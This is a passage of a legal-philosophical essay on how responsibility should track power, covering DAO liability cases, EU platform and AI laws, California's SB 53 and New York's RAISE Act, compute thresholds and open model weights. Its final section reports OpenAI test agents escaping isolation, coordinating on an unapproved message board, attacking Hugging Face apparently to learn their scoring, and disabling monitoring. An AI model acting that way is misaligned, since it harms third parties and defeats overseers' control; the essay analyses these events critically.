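Ooki DAO never answered the lawsuit. Anyone who defended it in court risked identifying themselves as a member and becoming personally liable, as a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Four outside parties filed arguments instead, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.

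On 8 June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment against the DAO. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, permanently banned the DAO from repeating them, and ordered its website closed. According to a CFTC statement (2023), the judgment included permanent trading and registration bans, and the order to close the website also applied to the firms hosting it. The smart contracts would presumably stay on the blockchain, but most customers would struggle to use them without a website.

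The judgment is limited evidence about who is responsible for a DAO, because the court assumed that the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations were true. When outside parties questioned whether token holders' votes gave them control of the platform, however, Judge Orrick answered that the holders controlled the keys. Since the penalty was against the DAO itself, he did not have to decide whether any individual voter should pay it.

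This met only half of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the DAO suffered consequences without ever explaining itself. The threat of unlimited personal liability may have made this worse by giving the people who could have explained the DAO's conduct a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Lido's large investors

In November 2024, another judge in the same court considered a narrower test in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024). Lido pools its customers' ether, a digital currency, and puts it up as collateral to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, in return for a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of Lido's tokens and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO and four of its investors, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, over the DAO's failure to register the tokens as securities.

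A company called Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software. Judge Chhabria replied that, on the facts alleged, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, the actions of "an entity run by people". Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they don't intend to be, and each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts.

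Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner. He said that the partners were those who could "meaningfully participate" in running the business. Chhabria found this plausible for three of the investors:

- Paradigm had bought a tenth of all the tokens and had reportedly guided Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million worth and announced that it would take part in governance.
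- Dragonfly had bought $25 million worth, and had then used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself.

The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought some tokens.

Dragonfly and Robot objected that a partner must have ultimate control of the business, and that none of the investors had it. Chhabria held that the partnership as a whole must have control, and that each partner only has to share in it. This is surely right, because otherwise five people could run a business together and each truthfully say that they did not control it.

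This test is fairer than the CFTC's because it is based on real influence. But it is less predictable, because nobody can say how many tokens make participation meaningful. Chhabria was also ruling only on whether the case could go ahead, and he left open the possibility that the partnership included just the founders, or everyone who had voted.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that people who buy tokens later could take on limitless liability for what the DAO did earlier, although Chhabria noted that partners may not be liable for acts before they joined. The post's solution is for founders to set up a company or another legal entity that limits what investors can lose. Customers and courts would then also have somebody to deal with. Founders who refuse to do this have little reason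 to complain when a court treats them as partners. Somebody who buys 132 tokens on an exchange has more reason to complain, because they had no say in how the founders organised the business.

### Software that nobody can change

Eight days after the Lido ruling, an appeals court decided a case about software that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash lets people pay ether into a shared pool and withdraw it at a different address, which makes the money hard to trace. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, its developers irreversibly gave up the power to alter the pools' smart contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it to launder stolen currency, and six users sued the Treasury.

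The law allowed the government to block foreign "property". Willett (2024), writing for the court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that no one can alter, remove or stop others from using. The sanctions had not prevented the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The ruling did not cover smart contracts that somebody could still change.

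The court's reasoning suggests a third test, whether anybody can intervene, in addition to voting and actual control. If nobody can stop a program, nobody has a duty to stop it, because *ought* implies *can*. But the court was interpreting one word in a sanctions law, so its decision is not a general theory of responsibility.

This does not excuse the people who released the software. A man who lets a lorry without brakes roll down a hill can be seriously at fault for letting it go, though not for failing to stop it halfway. The contribution principle alone is enough to make him responsible. Willett distinguished the software from the people who abuse it, and noted that US prosecutors had charged two of the developers with money laundering and that the Dutch authorities had arrested a third.

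Whether it was wrong to make the pools permanent depends on what the developers could foresee and on what good the pools would do. One of the six users had wanted to give money to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing it to him. Giving up control also protects users from the developers. Whoever holds the keys to a smart contract may be able to take the money in it, and that power is domination in Pettit's sense even if they never use it. Making the software permanent removes this domination, but it also rules out the kind of rescue bZeroX carried out in February 2020. Developers therefore need to be much surer that a program is safe before they give up the keys than while they still have them.

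Some legislators want to keep a way to fix a DAO when something goes wrong. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation requiring that a DAO's smart contracts "be capable of upgrade or amendment", and points out that complying could bring the contracts back within the Treasury's sanctions power.

### A thousand holders and five large ones

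Most DAOs have not spread control very far. This is the first problem with an argument their supporters can make, that spreading control reduces everyone's responsibility because it reduces everyone's power. Token holders can usually lend their votes to a *delegate*, and *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined who held the delegated votes in 52 DAOs. The largest delegate held 45.0% of them on average. The five largest together held a median of 88.7%, and in the median DAO two delegates were enough for a majority.

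Other studies have also found that voting power in DAOs is concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites Cong and colleagues' analysis of 342 DAOs, in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured inequality in several major DAOs on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same voting power and 1 means one person has it all. All of them scored above 0.94.

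This is partly because founders and early investors start with most of the tokens, as they did at Lido. The voting rules also contribute, according to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a study of 48 DAOs. For security, many DAOs require people to register or lock up their tokens before voting, and small holders are probably the least likely to bother. Most holders of Tornado Cash's token had never taken this step.

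Suppose 1,000 people hold a DAO's million tokens. Five have 170,000 each, together 85% of the total, which is close to the median above. The other 995 have about 151 each. The DAO is voting on whether to keep running an unlawful exchange.

If everyone votes, any three of the five can decide the result, because together they hold 51% of the votes. The 995 therefore have no power, since they cannot change the result even if they all vote the same way. If the five vote at random, with even odds, each of them decides the result when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5% of the time. Among 1,001 people with equal votes, each would have about a 2.5% chance of deciding it. Each of the five therefore has about as much power as a member of a five-person committee.

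The proposal passes, and a court imposes the same $643,542 penalty as in the Ooki case. Divided by tokens, the bill would be about $109,000 for each large holder and $97 for each small one. But the court may be able to make one person pay it all, so it matters a great deal who counts as responsible:

| | Voted? | Shares actual control? | Able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large holder who votes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two others |
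| Large holder who never votes | No | Doubtful | Yes, with two others |
| Small holder who votes | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Small holder who never votes | No | No | Hardly |

(The small holders are not quite powerless. If one large holder stays away, the other four may split evenly and leave the decision to the 995.)

The voting test gets the two middle rows the wrong way round, because it holds liable a small holder who voted against the exchange and excuses a large one who could have helped to close it but did nothing. Actual control is the best test for liability, at least where the people in control knew or should have known what the DAO was doing. The ability to intervene is a better test of who has a duty to act. Under the capacity principle, the silent large holder ought to start voting, and would deserve some blame for continuing not to. Blame also depends on how somebody voted, so a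 large holder who argued against the exchange and lost deserves much less of it than the other four.

However, token holders should not always vote more. Trading platforms such as Binance and Coinbase hold large numbers of tokens, and *Slaying the Dragon* reports that they have never voted with them. If they hold the tokens for customers, voting would give them power over the DAO that nobody meant them to have, and it would be better to let the customers vote.

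*Systematizing DAO Governance* measured how much voting power delegates had, not whether they acted together. Concentrated votes are also less alarming when token holders have delegated them, because in most systems holders can take their votes back from a delegate who uses them badly. That makes the delegate accountable under Grant and Keohane's delegation model, but it doesn't protect the platform's customers, who may own no tokens and can still lose their savings.

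So the argument that less power means less responsibility protects most of the 995, but not the five. It also doesn't protect the DAO as a whole, because Ooki's token holders ran the same platform with the same keys as the company had, and customers were in just as much danger.

### When does nobody control a network?

Congress has been considering a bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, that would lighten some duties once nobody controls a network. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025, but the Senate failed to advance it on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50 and that the bill was still pending on 22 October.

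In the House's version, the people who issue a token must keep publishing information about the project until its network is "mature". Among other conditions, no person or group under common control may be able to change how the network works on their own or direct 20% or more of the votes. The reasoning is sensible, because issuers have to publish information on the grounds that they know more than buyers do about their own plans, and there are fewer plans to disclose if nobody is in charge. This supports ending the duty to publish, but it doesn't justify excusing anyone from paying for harm.

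The 20% limit would catch one dominant owner but not a small ruling group. The five large holders have 17% each, so if they are independent they all pass, even though any three can outvote everyone else. If two agreed to vote together, they would have 34% and fail. A better test would be the smallest number of holders who could form a majority, which is three in this example and two in the median DAO.

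A limit like this also depends on which votes the law counts. The largest delegates' average share of 45.0% was a share of the votes that holders had delegated, not of all the tokens. If holders have delegated only two-fifths of a DAO's tokens, a delegate with 45% of the delegated votes controls the votes of only 18% of all the tokens. A regulator who counted every token could therefore find the network mature even though one delegate had nearly a majority of the delegated votes.

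## Laws that ask more of the largest companies and AI developers

The digital-asset bill lifts some duties from a network once no single holder has too many votes, while European competition law adds a duty once a company is powerful enough. In *Michelin v Commission*, the European Court of Justice (1983) considered discounts offered by Michelin's Dutch subsidiary, which sold more than half of the replacement tyres for lorries and buses in the Netherlands. Dealers got an extra discount if they met yearly sales targets, but the subsidiary did not confirm the targets clearly in writing, so a dealer who bought a rival's tyres in November could not be sure of still getting the discount. The Court ruled that being dominant is not wrong in itself, but that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct damage competition, however it became dominant.

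A single rule against shutting out competitors may apply to every company, even if only a dominant one can break it. A small tyre maker could have legally offered the same discount, which looks like a stricter standard for the powerful, but dealers could easily have ignored a small company's discount. Allendesalazar, a competition lawyer, suggests a similar reading, in which the phrase only indicates when a company should realise that its practices could exclude rivals. The single-rule reading also fits the example of the swimmers at the lake.

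The special responsibility is also narrow. Michelin had to avoid damaging competition but did not have to help its rivals, so even a defender of the contribution principle can accept it.

### Counting users

It can take years to decide whether a company is dominant, because the two sides first argue about which market it is in. Two EU laws from 2022 use numerical thresholds instead. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year they must assess how their services might spread illegal content, harm children or distort elections. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Users post most of the illegal content, so the DSA is closer to the capacity principle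 than *Michelin* is.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions over a set period. The company must have a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users. A gatekeeper may not, for example, favour its own products over a rival's in search rankings. The European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeated offences.

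The DMA's thresholds can include services that are not important gateways for businesses and miss others that are, but the Commission has some freedom to correct these errors. In 2023 it decided not to designate Gmail, accepting that the service had enough users but was not an important gateway. In 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system even though it had too few users to meet the threshold. This approach seems sensible because the regulator does not have to prove the obvious cases and can still deal with exceptions. The EU's due diligence directive is cruder, since a company's size determines whether the directive covers it.

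### The lines for AI developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one that runs a chatbot, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the presumption is mistaken. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

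The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

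California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two lines. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large one has further duties:

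- It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

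The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers can incur it. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and most of the same duties. But the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators had originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

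European fines grow with a company's turnover, unlike American ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of €600 million in Europe. In California, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that has only just become large, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A company can commit several violations, and bad publicity may hurt it more than the fine. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, and California is suing OpenAI for allegedly endangering the public, as the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced. Still, a penalty that is proportionally smallest for the biggest companies is poorly suited to making accountability rise with power.

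The larger weakness of SB 53 is that developers write the standard themselves. The enforceable duty is to follow the company's own plan, however modest. The law's opening comes close to saying that duties grow with power, since it declares that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this only states what the legislature intended. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that no law requires safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This seems fair about SB 53, though less so about the AI Act, which requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. SB 53 can also penalise a company for breaking a strict promise that its rival never made. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising less, just as the Loblaw ruling gives brands a reason to inspect less.

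### Could Congress override the states?

SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law.

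Members of Congress have drafted bills that would hold AI developers to stricter standards. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws but give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

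Overriding state laws would not necessarily weaken accountability. A federal power to block a model would be much stronger than a $1 million fine, and developers would have one set of rules to follow. The House draft is more worrying because it would stop states from acting for three years, which is a long time in AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

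### A model between two lines

Developers can estimate whether a model will cross a line before they train it. For the usual kind of language model, the approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

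Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens. Its training takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is more than three times the European line and just over a third of the Californian one. The table shows how the laws would treat this model and a larger one, assuming that the developers offer them in the EU and both states, and that the RAISE Act is in force:

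| Developer's yearly revenue | Training operations | AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | No duties for this model |
| $20 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | No duties for this model |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties, no fines |
| $20 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties and fines |

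Both states also count any later training by the developer. If the developer trained the 400-billion-parameter model further, using twice as much computation as the original training, the total would be 10.8 × 10^25 operations, and the model would cross the American threshold as well.

### What do the numbers measure?

Training computation measures *power to*, and only indirectly power over anybody. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the main reasons for using it. Among models of the same type, it correlates strongly with what they can do, and it is fairly easy to define and check. Training with that much computation also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that go into it, and prepare for them. This is an advantage over Burke's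 test, which required proof that an abuse was already great and habitual.

In Lazar's terms, the DSA's count of users measures concentration, or how many people one company can affect. It is a poor measure of degree, or how much the company can affect each person, since 45 million people may rely on one service for their livelihood and look at another only twice a month. The DMA's count of business users is a better sign of dependence. Revenue mostly measures what a company can afford to spend on compliance. A small company's limited budget is a good reason to excuse it from paperwork, but not from keeping a dangerous model secure.

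None of these figures covers the businesses that use a model. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns that developers may have "authority without consequence", and argues that the more authority an actor has over what an AI system does, the more of the consequences it should bear. For example, a bank that lets a model approve payments knows its customers and will lose money if the model makes a mistake. Wang would therefore give the bank the final say over its payments, but accepts that the developer should test for dangers the bank cannot see. This division seems right, and it implies that a developer's duties should not excuse the bank from doing its own checks.

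The amount of computation used to train a model has also become a worse guide to its ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1 models from 2024, which reasoned before answering and did better with more time to think. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models of the time at coding and mathematics, though its training had almost certainly taken fewer than 10^26 operations. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, and a rule applied to each model separately would miss them.

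It is also becoming harder to say what counts as training. For example, it is unclear whether a developer should include the computation another model used to write some of the training data, or count the repeated part twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. A developer close to the threshold has an obvious interest in the answers. Regulators could settle these questions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the answers to become outdated quickly, and different states may give different ones.

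The Center for Data Innovation proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which officials would update. Capabilities are what people are worried about, but if finding a dangerous one brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look. The law could avoid this by using a crude numerical threshold to decide who has to run tests, and the test results to decide what else they must do. The Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold as technology improves, whereas SB 53 only requires a yearly review that recommends changes.

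### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer than the model. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so this year. They compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a bank's failure to control its risks can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

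The comparison is persuasive because some of the dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm. It might also use a model to trade on financial markets without releasing it. Supervising the company would cover all of these. Spending is also a better measure than revenue, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell can train a very powerful model.

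The most serious objection is that a small company might find a much cheaper method. If it trained a dangerous model for $200 million, the law would not apply to it, though people would be in just as much danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that officials may have to adjust the figure, but expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models do. They may be right, although a single exception could do a great deal of harm. California's legislators anticipated the problem and acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need a further law.

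Any sharp threshold also treats similar companies differently. A developer that spends $1.01 billion is hardly more dangerous than one that spends $990 million, and a company near the threshold may delay a project or move some spending into another category. Clear rules have this drawback, but it is modest if the duties increase in steps. SB 53 has one such step, between frontier developers and large frontier developers. The laws could add more steps or, like the DMA, let the regulator make exceptions.

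Critics of regulation often worry that it protects established companies, which can afford lawyers more easily than their challengers can. A high spending threshold avoids most of this problem because it exempts start-ups. A fixed computation threshold can become worse over time, because more small developers cross it as computation gets cheaper. Any threshold may still discourage challengers from growing past it, and established companies may help write the rules. A 2026 Lawfare proposal for an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer includes safeguards against capture by the industry, such as a supervising agency and appeals to the courts.

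It seems best to cover a developer if either its spending or its model's computation is high enough, and to apply the duties to the whole company. SB 53 is already partly like this, since its thresholds depend on computation and revenue, and its duties cover matters such as cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. Supervisors must also be able to judge what they receive because, in Bovens's terms, a forum cannot hold anyone to account if it cannot understand the answers to its questions. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, warns that some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so even full access may not reveal how they normally act.

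### Models that anyone can download

A developer can also give its power away by publishing a model's *weights*, the parameter values set by training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run, copy and retrain the model. This decentralises power thoroughly, and the developer cannot reverse it because it cannot delete other people's copies.

Anyone with a copy of a released model can change that copy, but nobody can change all the copies. This differs from Tornado Cash's pools, which nobody can alter at all. Each user is therefore responsible for what they do with the model, but nobody has a duty to withdraw it from circulation, because nobody has the power to do so.

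The argument for releasing models is that it checks concentrated power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski criticises a few companies for deciding who may work with the best models and which research they may do. He describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Pettit would call this domination, because users still depended on the company's goodwill after the reversal. Someone with their own copy of a model does not depend on the developer in this way. Independent researchers can also study the model and find faults the developer missed.

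But publishing the weights does not spread power evenly. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the model with 400 billion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's working memory can hold. Universities and companies could run it, but most people would have to rent computers. Konwinski wants a public research effort with enough computers, money and talent to work on the most advanced models, and does not argue for "openness at all costs".

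The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody may be able to act in an emergency. Suppose someone discovers that a model gives reliable help with making a biological weapon. A developer that has kept the weights to itself can block the user, repair the safeguards or switch the model off. It can do none of this once thousands of people have copies, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little retraining. The developer can still be to blame for releasing the weights, as in the example of the lorry without brakes.

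Publishing a model adds less danger if a rival is certain to publish an equally capable one soon, and a developer might use this to justify a release. But developers are seldom certain of what rivals will do, and if several of them reason this way, they may bring about the release that each expected from the others. Keeping a model closed is not perfectly safe either, since a thief can steal the weights, or the company may fail to act.

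So it makes sense to treat open release as a strong check on power for models whose worst likely misuse society can tolerate, and as a mistake for models that could help to kill large numbers of people. Many models will fall between these. For some of them, it would help if the developer kept the model closed while others prepared defences against it, and published the weights later.

The AI Act draws a similar distinction, but bases it on systemic risk and does not ban release. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says that developers of open models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties if they make no money from the model and publish its parameters, its architecture and information about its use. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of such models, including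 open ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure. A company that gave away the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have the same safety duties as one that sold access to it. SB 53 has no exemption for open models.

The AI Act is less effective against people who alter a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model may take on a developer's duties, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Removing the model's safeguards would probably take a tiny fraction of that, so the person who made it more dangerous would normally escape those duties. The original developer would still have them but could no longer control the altered copy.

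## OpenAI's runaway agents: a lawsuit, a pledge and the standard of care

A developer can also lose control of a model that it has never released. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as *agents*, programs that pursue a task through many steps without waiting for a person's instructions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get online and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

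METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

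The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what its agents were doing only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. The damage seems to have been modest compared with what agents with these abilities could do to a hospital or a bank.

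The 700 agents acted together with no person giving orders, but OpenAI started them all and could have stopped them all if it had been watching. Although the work was decentralised, one company kept the power to end it. The contribution principle is therefore enough to make OpenAI responsible, and the open question is how much care it owed. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the lawyers behind a class action over the hack also argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

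### California's suit

In August, 15 states called on OpenAI to be more open about the hack. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information.

On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has two named defendants: OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes the two claims:

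- *Unfair competition.* California accuses OpenAI of breaking state law and misleading people. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely.
- *Public nuisance.* This is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as a clear road or clean air. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

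California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also describes later discoveries, including attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

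Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky practices. The penalties might be tiny, because California law limits them to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition statute. If each incident were one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents would total at most $200,000, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a statement misled, so the total could be far higher. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than any penalty.

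California is asking for the ordinary standard of care but more than ordinary accountability, which is close to Lord Acton's position on popes. Bonta told reporters that the same law applies to a car or a toy, since nobody may build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. But on disclosure, the state's lawyers argue that OpenAI owes a much fuller explanation than it has given, particularly because its products have "such broad-reaching capabilities".

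### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the hack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

This is partly right, because no developer knows how to build highly capable agents that reliably do what people want, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Duball reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, warned prospective investors in September that autonomous systems could increase the potential for harm. But OpenAI did not need to make its agents fully reliable to avoid attacking Hugging Face. It could have tested them on computers with no physical connection to the internet, or noticed within an hour that hundreds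 of them were attacking another company.

American courts dealt with a similar excuse in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tug that lost a barge of coal in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The tug had no working radio, so its captain missed the forecast. The owners pointed out that hardly any tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled against them in 1932. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may lag behind, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

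Hand's reasoning applies more strongly to an industry of a few large companies. A small tug owner could truthfully say that other people had set the custom, but OpenAI is one of a handful of companies whose practices set it. If common practice excused those companies, the ones with the most power to raise the standard would benefit most from leaving it low.

Pusateri's separate complaint about fairness is legitimate if other developers' agents have done comparable damage and California ignores it, but it does not give OpenAI a defence. The suit could also discourage disclosure. California's most damaging figure, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI, and Boone notes that Bonta also cites the company's report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A developer that searched less carefully for such incidents would have had fewer to admit. Courts could reduce this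 effect by treating concealment much more harshly than honest reporting.

### How power enters the law of negligence

The best-known test of carelessness in American law also comes from Hand. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who should have been looking after it had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that this depended on three things: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

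B < P × L

Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 1% risk of an accident. If the accident would do $100 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 million, and the law does not require the precaution. If it would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, and leaving out the precaution is negligent. Even if the precaution only halved that risk, it would save $50 million on average, five times its cost.

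So an actor who can do a hundred times as much harm may have to take precautions that others can reasonably omit. The same formula applies to everyone, just as a single standard applied to the swimmers at the lake. Under the formula, only the power to cause harm matters. A start-up with $50 million a year and the same agents as OpenAI would have to take the same $10 million precaution, and if it could not afford to, it should not run the test. SB 53, by contrast, exempts developers with lower revenue from fines.

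The design of OpenAI's experiment increased both P and L. California alleges that the company leaves out or removes safeguards while testing. There can be a good reason for this, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But a company that tests a model without safeguards needs stronger containment. The risk was not entirely unexpected either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

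California's two claims do not require the state to prove negligence, although a judge deciding whether a nuisance is unreasonable may weigh similar factors. Florida does accuse OpenAI of negligence, among other things, in a June suit about ChatGPT that also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

Hand's test has two drawbacks when the powerful actor is an AI developer. A court needs at least rough values for P and L, and nobody has a good record of past catastrophes to estimate them from. The test also lets people impose risks on strangers whenever prevention costs more than the expected loss. If a precaution costs $10 million and the expected loss is $9 million, the developer may go ahead without it, and if the accident happens, the victims bear the loss even though they never agreed to the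 risk.

### Paying without fault

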